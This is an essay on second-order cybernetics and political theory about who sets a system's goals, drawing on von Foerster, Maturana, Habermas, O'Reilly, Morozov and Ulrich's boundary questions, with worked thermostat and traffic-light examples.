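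Von Foerster was reluctant to judge such cases because he distrusted moral codes. He said that someone who imagines standing apart from the world tells others "Thou shalt", while someone who sees himself as part of it can only tell himself "I shall". Yet he also proposed that people should always try to act so as to increase the number of choices. If everyone ought to follow this principle, it is a "Thou shalt", but if it is only his own resolution, it gives him no grounds to object to a planner who has resolved to do the opposite. He could consistently answer that he was inviting people to adopt the principle and hoping they would, but the planner could still decline.

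### Can someone inside a system see its goal?

Glanville thought that including the observer in a system made the notion of its purpose doubtful. Someone on the shore sees a ship keep turning towards a port and calls the connection a purpose. To do this, the person must be separate from both ship and port. An observer inside the system lacks that separation and so cannot tell the goal from the rest of the system. Glanville concluded that goals and purposes are features of first-order descriptions. He argued that nobody inside a system could know whether it had a goal, but he did not deny that it had one.

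Glanville's argument that people inside a system cannot discern its goal does not undermine Pask's second-order stipulation, because people can set a purpose without discerning one. An office worker who wants the room at 23 °C knows this without watching herself walk to the dial. Glanville's argument counts against an employee who claims to know what the firm is really for, but not against one who says what she would like the firm to do, which is all that Pask's stipulation requires. Maturana, who allowed purposes only in descriptions and in what people want, would have agreed with at least that much.

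Glanville also argued that control is always shared. We usually say that the switch on the wall controls the boiler, but the boiler's heat also turns the switch on and off. He wrote that each controls the other, so control lies between them and neither is really the controller.

That is true of causes inside the loop, but the dial is outside it. When somebody turns the dial from 20 to 23 °C, the switch and the boiler both respond to the new setting, and neither can change it back. Similarly, a firm's departments may constantly adjust to one another, and so share control in Glanville's sense, while the owner alone decides their common goal.

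### Three people and one thermostat

People who each set their own purposes may still need to agree on one for a system they share. Suppose three colleagues share a room and want it at 21, 23 and 28 °C. Each has chosen freely and accepts responsibility for the choice, but the room can have only one temperature. Taking the middle request gives 23 °C. Averaging gives 24 °C but rewards exaggeration, since the colleague who wants 28 °C can get it by asking for 40. They could also take turns. The rule determines who gets their way, and the colleagues cannot derive the right rule from their autonomy alone.

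The advice to increase the number of choices helps only sometimes. Desk fans and small heaters give all three colleagues more choices, but handing the dial to one of them gives her more and leaves the others with fewer. Sweeting objects on a larger scale that, on a finite and unequal earth, it matters whose possibilities increase, whose do not, and what resources that takes. He finds that von Foerster's ethics is of limited help when people are in conflict, are unequal, or need to act together.

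Von Foerster would have pointed to dialogue. The 1979 corollary already paired every speaker with a listener, and in Paris he said that language, like the tango, takes two. Pask had worked out a detailed model of conversation, which Glanville summarises. Each speaker interprets what the other has offered and offers something back, rather than receiving a transmitted meaning. The other compares this reply with what he or she originally meant and corrects any error. Conversation is therefore a feedback loop that works well for clearing up misunderstandings. But the three colleagues may understand one another perfectly and still want three different temperatures. They also need some way to end the discussion and settle who takes part. One way is layered self-government, in which small groups decide what they can and pass the rest upwards, although somebody has to define the layers.

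Krippendorff traces the difficulty to the idea of an observer. He thinks second-order cybernetics explains too much by individual cognition, treats people mainly as observers though they also build and govern things, and treats language as description. This does little harm in biology, because living things carried on as before when Maturana and Varela published a new theory of them, but a theory of a social system can change the system. If managers come to believe that a company exists only to pay its shareholders, they may start to treat its staff differently. Krippendorff would therefore replace the observer with a participant, who knows a social system by taking part in it and is accountable to the other participants.

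Von Foerster had a fair reply to part of this. By the Paris talk, he was contrasting the observer who watches the world go by with the participant who changes himself and the world whenever he acts. They still differ on accountability. Von Foerster treats responsibility as something a person takes, while Krippendorff thinks others can also demand it, including those "who may have to live in the realities" that a person's ideas help to create. Krippendorff's version is more useful to someone whose jetty is under water, because it entitles the owner to an explanation from the official.

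Sweeting shows why taking responsibility is not enough by itself. People who say "that may be your ethics, but this is mine" sound as if they accept responsibility, but they withdraw from anyone who could hold them to it. He describes this as avoiding responsibility by claiming all of it for oneself, and the slave owner who answers only to himself is the extreme case.

Krippendorff's participants are supposed to be equals who account for themselves when asked. This is also an ethical requirement, and conversation cannot guarantee that people will meet it. An employee may ask the landlord to explain the temperature and get no reply. Votes, contracts, unions and courts exist partly to make such questions harder to ignore.

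Sweeting wants people to reopen frameworks that make questions look settled, which he calls "undeciding the decidable". A professional who works under a code of practice is responsible for following it but not for what it requires, while the people drafting it have to decide whose interests to include. Von Foerster's distinction can make the professional's position seem comfortable, since the code has already settled what to do. Sweeting's best example of reopening a settled question is the Montreal police. They had no right to strike, so they protested about their pensions by wearing brightly coloured trousers on duty, which turned what to wear to work into a choice.

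He rereads von Foerster's principle as advice to increase the number of decisions people make, rather than the number of options they have. For example, a tenant who can choose among ten heating tariffs has plenty of options, but would gain another decision by helping to decide whether the building should have a shared boiler at all. Sweeting concedes that people cannot keep questioning everything when they also have to act. Von Foerster could have accepted this reading of his principle, because his comparison with games implies that every framework rests on somebody's choice. But the reading weakens his emphasis on the individual. A single constable in pink trousers would probably have been reprimanded, whereas the protest had force because many joined in.

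### Who sets the goal-setter's goals?

If a council sets the level of the lake, one can ask who set the council's goals. Perhaps the voters did, but their parents, schools and newspapers influenced what they wanted, and so on without any obvious end. Yveline Rey, who interviewed von Foerster in Paris, raised a version of this question when she asked him whether a third-order cybernetics would follow the second. He replied that it could but would create nothing new, because second-order cybernetics already consists of concepts that apply to themselves. His example was "What is the purpose of 'purpose'?", meaning why people use the notion at all.

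This is a good answer when the series consists of descriptions. Von Foerster liked to say that it takes a brain to write a theory of the brain, so a complete theory has to cover its own author. The same theory would also cover anyone who studied that author. Another level adds another case of observing, which the theory already explains.

The answer is also tolerable when the series is made up of reasons. The official may want the lake lower to protect the houses, and want to protect the houses because people live in them, but eventually she will have no further reason to give. Von Foerster would say that she has then made a decision that no rule forced on her and that she is responsible for. Some arbitrariness remains, but any account of justification has to stop somewhere or go in a circle.

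What causes people's wants is a harder question. Ross Ashby had argued that a machine's highest rule always comes from outside it, and a sceptic could say the same of a person. Von Foerster partly agreed. In a passage that Sweeting quotes, he called schools "trivialization institutes", where children learn to answer "six" when asked what two times three is, although they might once have said "green". If a company has spent years teaching an employee to want what it wants, she may sincerely stipulate that purpose as her own. Saying that the circle closes does not resolve this, because in her case the circle includes the company.

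The best reply is that people don't invent purposes from nothing and don't need to. An inherited purpose can become a person's own if she can examine it, compare it with others and give it up without ruining herself. But autonomy then depends on conditions that no individual can dictate, such as access to information, the chance of another job, and critics who are free to speak. Whoever controls those conditions strongly influences everyone's goals, even in a society where all members formally set their own.

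### Two uses of "second-order"

People also use the term "second-order" for something much simpler, a loop that adjusts another loop. Take a learning thermostat that moves its set point every evening by half the distance to whatever temperature the occupant has chosen by hand:

new set point = old set point + 0.5 × (chosen temperature − old set point)

If the set point starts at 20 °C and the occupant always chooses 22 °C, the set point moves to 21, then 21.5, then 21.75. The inner loop holds the room at the set point, and the outer loop moves the set point toward the occupant's choice. But a designer picked 0.5 as the fraction of the gap to close at each step, and if a third loop adjusted that fraction, a designer would still have to choose how the third loop did so.

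Von Foerster and Pask use "second-order" to refer to an observer who answers for his or her own purposes, which requires no additional loop. A thermostat with a single loop is enough if the people in the room can say what they want and whoever set it to 20 °C will explain why. Dubberly and Pangaro (2015) use the term in this sense for design. They argue that people who tackle "wicked problems", which are so tangled that people disagree even about how to state them, must make their values explicit and accept responsibility for justifying them by argument.

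When writers on AI refer to second-order cybernetics, they often mean only its feedback loops. In *Towards Open Complex Human—AI Agents Collaboration System for Problem-Solving and Knowledge Management*, Wu and Or (2025) propose a three-layer design for people and AI agents working together and present its two feedback loops as aligned with second-order cybernetics. They also recall Wiener's view that machines rely on people to define their objectives, but the number of loops in a design doesn't affect which people define those objectives.

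Mick Ashby defines a series of regulators using the engineering sense. His first-order regulator has a model of the thing it regulates, and his second-order regulator also has a model of itself. Examples of the second order are a robot that detects that one of its arms has failed and carries on with the other, and the committee that sets American interest rates, which has to allow for the six weeks or so before it can act again. A third-order regulator adds a model of acceptable behaviour and vetoes any action that would violate it. Mick Ashby offers this as proof that von Foerster was wrong to say a third order would create nothing new.

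The proposal has merit for robots, because a robot cannot take responsibility in von Foerster's sense and a dependable restraint is therefore worth having. Von Foerster would have objected to using the same scheme for people, because a person who has no option of acting badly has no decision to answer for. Mick Ashby also equates ethical behaviour with what the surrounding culture accepts, and in practice with obeying its laws. Under unjust laws, his third-order regulator would veto the actions of anyone who tried to use it to resist them, and so would enforce the obedience von Foerster warned against. Somebody also has to write the model of acceptable behaviour, so the goals at the highest level would again come from a client's specification.

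## Maturana: purposes lie in our descriptions and wants

Von Foerster, who wanted people inside a system to set their own purposes, took from Humberto Maturana the proposition that anything said is said by an observer. Maturana drew a more radical conclusion from it, that the system has no purpose of its own. "A living system is not a goal-directed system", Maturana (1970) wrote in *Biology of Cognition*, and he thought that people who say otherwise have mixed their own point of view into the explanation.

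### Living things without purposes

In the 1960s Maturana taught biology to medical students in Santiago, who kept asking him what living things have had in common ever since life began. He could list features such as growth, heredity and reproduction, but he couldn't tell when the list was complete without already knowing what a living thing was. He couldn't answer with purposes or functions either, because they describe a thing by its relation to something else.

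His answer, developed with Francisco Varela, was autopoiesis, or self-production. *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (Maturana and Varela, 1980) defines an autopoietic system as a network of processes that makes the components that keep the network running and mark it off from its surroundings. A cell, unlike a car, makes its own parts. It produces its enzymes and the molecules of its membrane, and these allow it to keep producing them.

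Maturana and Varela hold that an explanation of a cell describes its components and how they act on their neighbours. Suppose component A acts on B, B then acts on C, and the cell produces less of D as a result. An onlooker who sees the whole chain may say that A controls D, or that A's function is to limit D. But only the separate contacts happen in the cell, and the words "control" and "function" come from the onlooker's view of the whole. Likewise, a machine's use belongs to a description of the machine in a wider setting. They accept that mentioning the use is a handy shortcut, since a listener who hears that a machine is for grinding coffee can imagine much of it unaided, but it doesn't explain how the machine works.

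Maturana illustrated the point with two groups of thirteen builders. The first group has a leader and a full set of plans. In the second, each worker has a copy of the same book, which only tells workers what to do in each position they might be in. It never mentions a house, a pipe or a window. Both groups build a house, but the second group need not know that they are building one, even when they have finished. Maturana thought that genes and nervous systems work like the second group's book.

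The example shows that a process can reach a result without containing any picture of it. But whoever wrote the book presumably wanted a house. Genes had no author, so the comparison supports Maturana's view of organisms but the engineer's view of artefacts.

### Triggering and specifying

Maturana's other main argument came from experiments on colour vision that he and his colleagues began in 1964. They could not explain the colours people see by matching nerve cell activity to the light reaching the eye, since many different mixtures of light give the same experience of colour. They had more success when they related activity in the retina to the experience of colour. Maturana concluded that light triggers activity in the nervous system, but that the nervous system determines what that activity is.

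*Reality* (Maturana, 1988) states this as a general principle called structural determination. At any given moment, a system's structure (its components and the relations between them) determines every change the system can undergo. An outside event can trigger a change but cannot specify which one. For example, the same push of a finger rings a doorbell, stops an escalator and makes a cat walk away.

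Maturana compared a living system to a pilot flying on instruments in the dark, who keeps the dial readings within certain limits. When the pilot steps out, friends congratulate him on a perfect landing, which puzzles him because he only kept the readings within those limits. The landing exists only in the friends' description. The comparison doesn't explain who set the limits, which an engineer would still want to know.

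Structural determination does not by itself rule out purpose. A thermostat's structure also fixes its responses, yet Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow could call its behaviour purposeful, because they meant only that it corrects errors. Jonas thought animals have purposes because they can fail to go on existing. He could even use Maturana and Varela's claim that a living system subordinates every change to keeping its own organisation, and disintegrates when it fails to keep it. *On the naturalisation of teleology* (García-Valdecasas, 2021) recounts how several later theorists have similarly used versions of autopoiesis to explain the purposiveness of organisms, although the original theory was meant to do without purpose.

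Maturana was right that biologists can explain how a cell works without citing a purpose as a cause, but whether an organism has a stake in its own survival remains open. His view of government doesn't depend on the answer, because a society is much less likely than an animal to have purposes.

### What becomes of a social goal

Maturana wrote about society in his introduction to the 1980 book, and he alone took responsibility for that introduction. He and Varela had planned an appendix on social and ethical questions but never agreed on its contents. Maturana defined a society as a collection of interacting living systems that form the surroundings in which each of them stays alive. Only the members can want things, because the society is the pattern of their interactions and not a further being.

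If that is right, a "social goal" is something that certain people say and want. Suppose a finance minister announces that the economy needs lower wages. An economy has no needs of its own, so a listener can ask who wants the result, what they expect to get from it and who will be paid less. Some statements about needs are true whoever makes them. For example, if the council wants the lake below 2.4 metres in a wet spring, it needs to open the gates early. The minister's statement may also be true in this way, for instance if lower wages are the only way to keep exports at their present level, but it leaves out that goal and the people who want it.

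Maturana accepted that societies keep themselves stable, much as bodies do. Children grow into the conduct that keeps their society going, so he called a society "essentially a conservative system". A defender of social goals might conclude that stability is therefore a society's goal. But Maturana thought that this process stabilises the society as a unit, whatever happens to its members' well-being. He thought that a society left to itself therefore drifts towards totalitarianism, and that any other course requires an ethical choice. He offered no historical evidence for the drift, and plenty of dictatorships have fallen, but his argument still shows why an arrangement's ability to keep itself going is no reason to want it.

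Structural determination also affects what a government can do. If the government gives every household a grant for heating, one family may turn up the thermostat, another may pay off a debt and a third may save the money. Officials decide on the grant, but each household's circumstances and habits determine how it responds. A government can still control people if it knows them well enough to choose triggers whose effects it can predict, as advertisers do.

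### Objectivity as a way to compel

Officials can also hide a choice of goals by appealing to reality. Maturana opens his 1988 article by observing that people who want to compel others, but cannot or will not use brute force, offer what they claim is an objective rational argument. He wrote that when people argue this way, "a claim of knowledge is a demand for obedience." Anyone who refuses then seems to be defying the facts rather than the speaker.

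He supported this with the example of a trout leaping at a hook dressed with feathers. Until the hook catches it, the trout experiences catching a fly. Maturana thought people are in the same position. They can call an experience an illusion only by comparing it with another experience, which may also turn out to be an illusion. Agreement does not help, because a group cannot make a distinction that none of its members can make. So nobody can check a statement against a reality independent of all observers, or claim the authority of such a reality.

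Maturana proposed putting objectivity "in parenthesis", which means treating a statement as valid among people who accept its premises. He thought science could carry on as before. Scientists would still propose a mechanism that would produce what they want to explain, deduce what else they should observe, and keep the explanation only while those observations hold. But an argument can compel only people who already accept its premises. A speaker can only "seduce" others into accepting those premises. In 1970 he had called this "aesthetic seduction", by which he meant winning people over to a way of living designed to meet their desires. If seduction fails, the two sides can look for a way to live together, separate with mutual respect, or reject each other and take responsibility for doing so.

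The trout is an awkward example for Maturana, because the hook was in the water before the trout knew about it and would have caught the trout whatever its premises. People's mistakes show that their claims are fallible, but those claims can still be about things that exist independently. Maturana's own case is circular in that it rests on claims about eyes and nerve cells. *Distinguishing the Observer*, an interpretation of his work, defends this circularity as deliberate, since on his account an organism can build theories, including theories of organisms, only from its own experience. That may make his theory consistent, but it could still be false.

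Appeals to fact can also protect people with little power. Suppose families beside a lake have a laboratory report that shows mercury from a factory in their drinking water. They want to make the owner stop, and they should be able to. The owner might reject their demand by arguing that both sides live in equally legitimate realities.

Maturana's argument is much better when he applies it to goals. The report can show that the mercury is there, and doctors can show what it does to children. We can conclude that the factory should close only if the children's health matters more than the factory's output. Nearly everyone accepts that premise, so nobody states it. If the dispute were about a faint smell, people would disagree about whether getting rid of it mattered more than the output, and an expert who said that the data required closure would be demanding obedience to an opinion.

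### Machines and desires

In *Metadesign*, an essay dated August 1997, Maturana considered the idea that machines would become intelligent enough to replace people as the next stage of evolution. He replied that machines are instruments of human design, and that progress, science and technology are not values in themselves. In his view, people have to face the question of what they want and whether they are willing to be responsible for wanting it.

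Maturana thought that people could build anything they chose to design, as long as the design respected how its materials behave. The fact that something is possible is therefore a poor reason to make it. New technology, including the internet, did not impress him. He expected people who wanted power or riches to use it to pursue them, and to go on living as they had before.

Maturana allowed that people might one day make robots that behaved just as we do, with emotions and self-consciousness, and that these robots might replace us. He thought they would still not be human, because their bodies would not have our history. He wrote that this future mattered to him and that "I do not want that to happen!", without claiming that evolution forbade it or that nature had other plans. On his theory, this is the honest way to state a purpose because it makes clear whose purpose it is.

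His claim that desires, not technology, guide modern life is less convincing. He argues in the same essay that how people live shapes the kind of human beings they become, and the machines they use every day are part of how they live. A machine without wants can therefore change what its users want, and they may come to want whatever it supplies. Its designers are still responsible for it, but they have to consider what people will want after years of using it as well as what they want now.

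Maturana also claimed in the essay that we always do what we want, even when we say that somebody forced us, because we want the consequences. In an example from the 1988 article, a boss tells an employee to leave for Valparaíso that day, although the employee has friends coming to dinner. He protests, then says "you're the boss" and agrees to go. Maturana held that the boss's superiority consists in the employee's obedience. This view removes the excuse of just following orders, but it overlooks that the boss decided what would happen if the employee refused, much as a robber makes a victim want to hand over her wallet by threatening her with a gun.

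Maturana's earlier account was better. In 1980 he wrote that a person is under "social abuse" when a social system uses him without treating him as a member and he cannot escape because his life is at stake. A person can be responsible for obeying while someone else is responsible for making disobedience so dangerous.

### Whose wants, and how to settle them

Maturana saw that if goals come down to wants, people with enough power can set everyone's goals by producing the wants. He wrote that a totalitarian society controls what its members experience so that they never look at it from outside, and removes dissidents before they can seduce others into doing so. He believed that no society could do this completely, because anyone who has language can fall in love, and a person who loves someone begins to notice what the society does to them. This is more a hope than an argument, since people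 have loved their families under every tyranny, and secret police have exploited that love by threatening the families.

Still, his worry about closed societies fits the condition for making an inherited purpose one's own, which is that a person can compare it with other purposes and give it up. The same condition helps to distinguish the seduction he recommended from manipulation. An advertiser who succeeds only by hiding what a product does, for example, leaves customers unable to compare it with others. In *Metadesign* he condemned manipulation and insisted that nobody can impose the way of living he favoured without denying it.

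People whose wants are genuine and incompatible still need a way to decide, as the three colleagues with one thermostat do. Farmers and boat owners who share a lake can separate only if some of them sell their property. Maturana described the society he wanted as anarchist, though he did not exclude every kind of authority. Relations of order would be temporary and depend on circumstances, and nobody would ask others to give up more autonomy than they would give up themselves.

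This rules out giving the farmers a permanent right to set the level, unless they would be content for the boat owners to have that right instead. It permits either an annual vote or taking turns. With sixty farmers and three boat owners, the choice between those procedures almost entirely determines who sets the level, and Maturana offers no way to make that choice.

Maturana's theory leaves room for criticizing a society. "All kinds of societies are biologically legitimate", he wrote, meaning that biology does not condemn any of them, but he added at once that they are not equally desirable. A theory that gave societies purposes would not help the critic much. If she says that the purpose of society is the welfare of its members, a dictator can say that it is the glory of the nation, and they are back to arguing about what each of them values. On Maturana's view, she can still describe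 what the regime does to people, show that they cannot leave, and try to persuade others not to put up with it.

But she cannot say that the dictator is wrong whether or not he shares her premises. Many people will think she should be able to, and Maturana's biology gives them no reason to change their minds. Even if cells contain no values, some values may be better justified than others. Maturana himself relied on a moral premise when he hoped for a society whose members see all human beings as equivalent to themselves. Von Foerster's argument also needed a premise of this kind, but Maturana was more open about it, since he held that every system of reasoning starts from premises that people accept without proof.

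### Where Maturana and von Foerster differ

Westermann's *The Art of Conversation* (2020) draws on von Foerster and Maturana and finds in second-order cybernetics an ethics of openness to what other people may do. The two men share that attitude but explain responsibility differently. Von Foerster held people responsible because no rule settles the questions they decide, which leaves them free. Maturana considered human beings deterministic systems, so he could not appeal to that freedom. For him, people act responsibly when they are aware of their desires and the likely consequences, and ask whether they still want them. This account has the advantage of holding even if everything a person does has a cause.

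Von Foerster and Maturana also differ in their advice. Von Foerster's principle was to increase the number of choices. Someone applying it to robots that might replace humanity would have to estimate whether building them would leave more choices or fewer, and for whom. Maturana could refuse to build them simply because he did not want them built. If other engineers did want to build them, he could not appeal to reality or evolution, and would have to persuade them to want something else.

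## The political critics: taking goals as given hides a choice

Maturana warned that a person can use a claim of knowledge to demand obedience. Political critics made a similar complaint about government by feedback. When officials manage an economy or a city's traffic this way, they usually take the goal as given, and people forget that somebody chose it. The result is depoliticization, which means treating a choice people could reasonably disagree about as a technical matter with a correct answer.

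The complaint combines three charges. The first is that choosing a variable and a target is already politics, and the Swiss planning theorist Werner Ulrich gave the best account of why. The technology critic Evgeny Morozov argued that in a feedback model, dissent counts as a disturbance to correct. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that governments let stability quietly replace any goal that citizens have debated. Answering one charge may not answer the others. For example, a city could hold a public debate about its traffic target and then treat every later protest as a disturbance to correct.

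### Habermas: stability in place of a debated end

Habermas wrote "Technology and Science as 'Ideology'" in 1968 for the seventieth birthday of the philosopher Herbert Marcuse, who had suggested that modern technology is in itself a form of domination. Habermas disagreed. He thought that people would always need technical control over nature, and that the danger lay in treating questions about how to live together as technical too.

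Habermas distinguished work from interaction. In work, people follow technical rules, and a farmer who ignores them gets a poor crop. In interaction, people follow norms that hold because they are recognised by others, who blame anyone who breaks them. "How can the government keep unemployment below 5%?" is a technical question. "Should a person's income depend on having a job?" is a practical question in Habermas's sense, which people can answer only by discussing which norms they are willing to live under.

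His argument about government was historical. Nineteenth-century defenders of capitalism justified it by the fairness of the market, where people exchanged things of equal value and the state kept out. Late in that century, governments began to intervene to prevent economic crises, and the more they intervened, the less the market looked like a natural order that justified itself. Governments then had to win people's loyalty another way, by promising growth, secure jobs and steady incomes. Politics became largely the work of fixing malfunctions. Experts can do that without public discussion, which might even get in the way, because citizens could question the arrangements that make the government's tasks look technical. This kind of government therefore depends on most people staying out of politics.

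In a feedback model of such a government, the set point is the continued running of the existing order, and strikes and bankruptcies are disturbances. Habermas described a technocratic programme to rebuild society on the pattern of self-regulating systems. He said nobody had even begun to carry it out anywhere, but he thought it already worked as an ideology, because people who picture society this way stop noticing the difference between technical and practical questions.

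A finance minister could fairly reply that most people want stability, and that any other goal is hard to pursue while prices double every month. Stability is therefore a reasonable goal, but choosing it doesn't settle who should bear the losses. A government can bring inflation down by raising interest rates, which puts some people out of work, or by freezing wages, which reduces other people's income. Habermas's charge applies when the minister presents one of these as the only possible course.

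The essay is also better on how governments justify themselves than on how citizens behave. Students protested in several countries the year it appeared, and Habermas himself looked to them as people who were not satisfied by the promise of higher incomes.

### O'Reilly's case for algorithmic regulation

Tim O'Reilly, an American publisher of computer books, thought governments used far too little feedback. He argued for more of it in *Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation*, his chapter in the 2013 collection *Beyond Transparency*. Car electronics, autopilots, spam filters and doctors adjusting a dose all regulate something, he wrote, and they have four things in common:

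- a deep understanding of the desired outcome
- measurement, in real time, of whether the outcome is occurring
- algorithms, meaning sets of rules, that make adjustments as new data arrive
- periodic, deeper checks on whether the algorithms themselves are right.

In *Algorithmic regulation*, the legal scholar Karen Yeung defines such a system more formally as one that collects data continuously and refines its own operations to reach "a pre-specified goal".

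O'Reilly complained that governments write rules and seldom check what the rules achieve. He had heard of a government job-search site for veterans that cost $5 million a year and had "a couple of hundred" users, or about $25,000 per user. When he asked a senior official whether anyone routinely calculated the cost per user, the official replied that it would be a good idea. In Honolulu, colleagues told a new head of information technology that the changes he wanted were against the law. When he asked to see the law, it turned out to be a policy somebody had introduced twenty years earlier. So written rules can also hide a choice, and for much longer than a screen of live data can.

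In O'Reilly's scheme, the legislature rather than an algorithm chooses the goals, as the client does in the engineer's view. Laws specify goals, rights, outcomes, authorities and limits, and officials keep updating the detailed regulations to achieve what the laws specify, as programmers update code. A speed limit could rise and fall with the traffic and the weather, because its purpose is to keep the roads safe.

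His best example of a government body that already works this way was the central bank. Most people accept its decisions, he wrote, because the desired outcomes are clear and it publishes its results. But US law requires the Federal Reserve to pursue both maximum employment and stable prices, and it doesn't specify how many jobs to give up for lower inflation. The bank's officials have to make that trade-off, and people can disagree about it even when both goals are clear to everyone.

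Tim McCormick put the general objection to O'Reilly in February 2014. He argued that some problems are "wicked" and that people with competing values don't agree on an outcome, so there isn't one for them to understand deeply. When O'Reilly restated his conditions in a later book, he changed the first from a "deep" understanding to a "clear" one. That is an improvement, since a goal can be clear to everyone without being right, but it doesn't answer McCormick's objection.

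O'Reilly warned that algorithmic regulation gives regulators more power, and that officials who collect data for one purpose are tempted to use them for another. He wanted strict limits on such uses, data that outsiders could audit, and tests of whether a system achieved its original goal as well as whether people complied with its rules. All these safeguards protect a goal that somebody has already chosen.

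### Morozov: dissent as a fault to correct

Morozov's *Guardian* article *The rise of data and the death of politics* (2014) attacked O'Reilly's chapter. Morozov did not deny that algorithmic regulation could work, but asked for whom it would work. Italian officials had tried out an "income meter", which compared what people spent with the income they declared. It could catch a shopkeeper who hid some of his takings, but not very rich families who had nothing to hide from it because they used offshore schemes or had got exemptions written into the tax law. Such a tool can succeed completely by its own measure and still miss the largest sums.

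He also denied that people can agree on ends and leave the means to technicians. Everyone wants health, education and security, he wrote, but they have long fought over whether the market or the state should provide them, and the choice affects how people live with one another.

O'Reilly could answer that elected legislators would have that argument when they wrote the law. Morozov is unfair to him on this point, since O'Reilly's chapter has legislators choose the goals and limits. But the goals it names are "safety, health, fairness, opportunity", which hardly anyone opposes. People disagree about what counts as fairness and how to measure it, and O'Reilly's scheme could easily leave those decisions to the people who write the code.

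Morozov's most original charge is that advocates of algorithmic regulation treat disagreement as a leftover from an age without enough data, rather than the result of opposed interests or ideas. One of his examples is a 2013 report by Westminster council in London and a local government think tank, which called for linking housing and council benefits to claimants' gym visits, recorded by smartcard. If a claimant stayed away because she thought her damp flat was making her ill and the council should repair it, the card would record only that she did not go. Her objection would look the same as laziness, and the system would cut her benefit in either case.

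People who complain to a regulator may want it to do its existing task better, or they may want it to do a different task. Feedback handles complaints about performance well. If a driver reports that a light has stuck on red, engineers fix it and the loop works better. But if a resident wants no through traffic on her street, no adjustment of the lights will satisfy her. Officials can record her complaint, but if they aim to reduce the number of complaints, they can do so by repairing crossings, persuading people or hiding the telephone number.

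This shows a weakness only in some feedback systems, because people can build one that sends objections about the goal to somebody who can change it. James Fox (2023), in *Dis/agreement in participatory organisations*, a doctoral thesis based on five case studies, proposes "spaces of dissent" inside organisations that govern themselves with cybernetic methods. He also warns of "knowledge priesthoods" in groups where only a few members understand the cybernetic model. Even if everyone in such a group has the right to object, most members may be unable to follow the diagram they are supposed to object to.

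Morozov saw value in some self-adjusting systems. He thought "ultrastability", Ashby's term for a system's ability to rearrange itself in response to unforeseen events, would have helped the welfare state, which was set up to protect people from specific evils and could not easily cope with new ones. He suggested a guaranteed basic income and communication networks that are free to use and hard to track, so that people could organise around causes no official had foreseen. His proposals deliberately leave the goals open, though somebody would still have to set the level of the income.

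### Ulrich: who draws the boundary

Werner Ulrich developed a set of questions from the charge that choosing a variable and a target is political. He started by distinguishing purposive systems, which pursue a purpose they have been given, from purposeful systems, whose members can work out and change the purpose. The American management theorist Russell Ackoff used the words in much the same way. In *Ackoff's ideas*, Berrisford says that Ackoff's purposive systems define their own activities but have fixed aims, while his purposeful systems also define their aims.

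Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had called a homing torpedo purposeful, but for Ulrich it is purposive at most. The same is true of a company whose staff may choose how to reach a sales target but may not discuss the target. To be purposeful, an organisation would have to spread the ability to think about purposes among all its members, encourage them to debate those purposes, and examine every plan for the values built into it. The distinction also changes how people assess a project. BetterEvaluation's *Critical system heuristics* explains that in a purposive evaluation, the goal is fixed beforehand and the evaluator looks only at the means.

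Ulrich introduced his method, critical systems heuristics, in a 1983 book. He argues in *A Brief Introduction to Critical Systems Heuristics (CSH)* that every claim about a problem or an improvement depends on boundary judgements, decisions about which facts and values to consider and which to leave out. Facts, values and boundaries depend on one another. If a road planner starts to care about noise, decibel readings become relevant facts, and people who live beside the road come inside the boundary.

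To bring these judgements into the open, Ulrich wrote twelve questions, three on each of four subjects. People should ask each question twice, once about what is the case and once about what ought to be. In slightly simplified form they are:

| Subject | What is the case? | What ought to be the case? |
|---|---|---|
| **Motivation** | Whose interests does the system serve? | Whose interests ought it to serve? |
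| | What is its purpose? | What ought its purpose to be? |
| | What counts as improvement? | What ought to count as improvement? |
| **Control** | Who can change the measure of improvement? | Who ought to be able to change it? |
| | Which conditions of success does the decision-maker control? | Which ought the decision-maker to control? |
| | Which conditions lie beyond the decision-maker's control? | Which ought to lie beyond it? |
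| **Knowledge** | Who counts as an expert? | Who ought to count as one? |
| | What counts as relevant knowledge? | What ought to count? |
| | What do people rely on as a guarantee of success? | What ought they to rely on? |
| **Legitimacy** | Who speaks for people whom the system affects but who have no part in running it? | Who ought to speak for them? |
| | What chance do those people have to free themselves from the assumptions of those who run it? | What chance ought they to have? |
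| | Which views of improvement do people consider, and how do they reconcile them? | Which ought they to consider, and how ought they to reconcile them? |

The fourth subject is legitimacy, the right to decide for others, as distinct from the power and the skill to do so. In *Critical Systems Heuristics*, Ulrich and Reynolds (2020) say that the first nine questions concern the people involved in a system and the last three concern people it affects who are not involved. They used the method in Guyana, where land-use projects affect the Makushi, an indigenous people who often have no direct part in them. Reynolds also used it to assess whether "participatory" planning in Botswana was as inclusive as its organisers claimed. In 1981, Ulrich had criticised a Chilean project to manage state industry by cybernetic methods.

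### A city that regulates average journey time

Suppose a city's computers time the traffic lights so as to minimise the average journey time of the cars that pass its sensors. Every morning 10,000 drivers come in, 8,000 of them by main roads and 2,000 from side streets. The computers give the main roads longer green lights. Each main-road driver saves 2 minutes and each side-street driver loses 5, so the total changes by:

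8,000 × 2 − 2,000 × 5 = 6,000 minutes saved

That is 0.6 minutes per driver. All four of O'Reilly's conditions can hold here. The outcome is clear, the sensors measure it, the algorithm adjusts the lights, and an annual check shows that average journey times have fallen.

Ulrich's question about what counts as improvement requires considering people the sensors miss. If 4,000 people cross the main roads on foot and each now waits 2 minutes longer, they lose 8,000 minutes in total. With pedestrians included, the city's travellers lose a net 2,000 minutes every morning, an average of nearly 9 seconds each, so the lights that counted as an improvement now count as a setback. Both calculations are correct. The "is" answer is the average for cars, but the "ought" answer could be the average for all travellers, the longest wait anyone faces, or the number of people injured.

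Ulrich's question about control is who can change that measure. It might be the software supplier, if the city signed a ten-year contract that fixes the measure and lets the supplier charge for changes. Councillors who thought they were buying a tool would then have given away part of their power to set goals. Most people would say the council should be able to change the measure, and a clause in the next contract could allow this.

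At present, only sensor readings count as relevant knowledge. A school crossing attendant may know that children start running through gaps in the traffic when they have waited more than a minute. Her knowledge should count too. It links waiting time to safety, so it affects the choice of target as well as the timing of one light.

Motoring organisations speak for drivers, but there may be nobody to speak for the children, for people who stopped visiting a friend because the road had become too hard to cross, or for those who will live on the side streets in ten years. People who give up a journey are no longer counted in the figures, so if their journeys were longer than average, the average falls.

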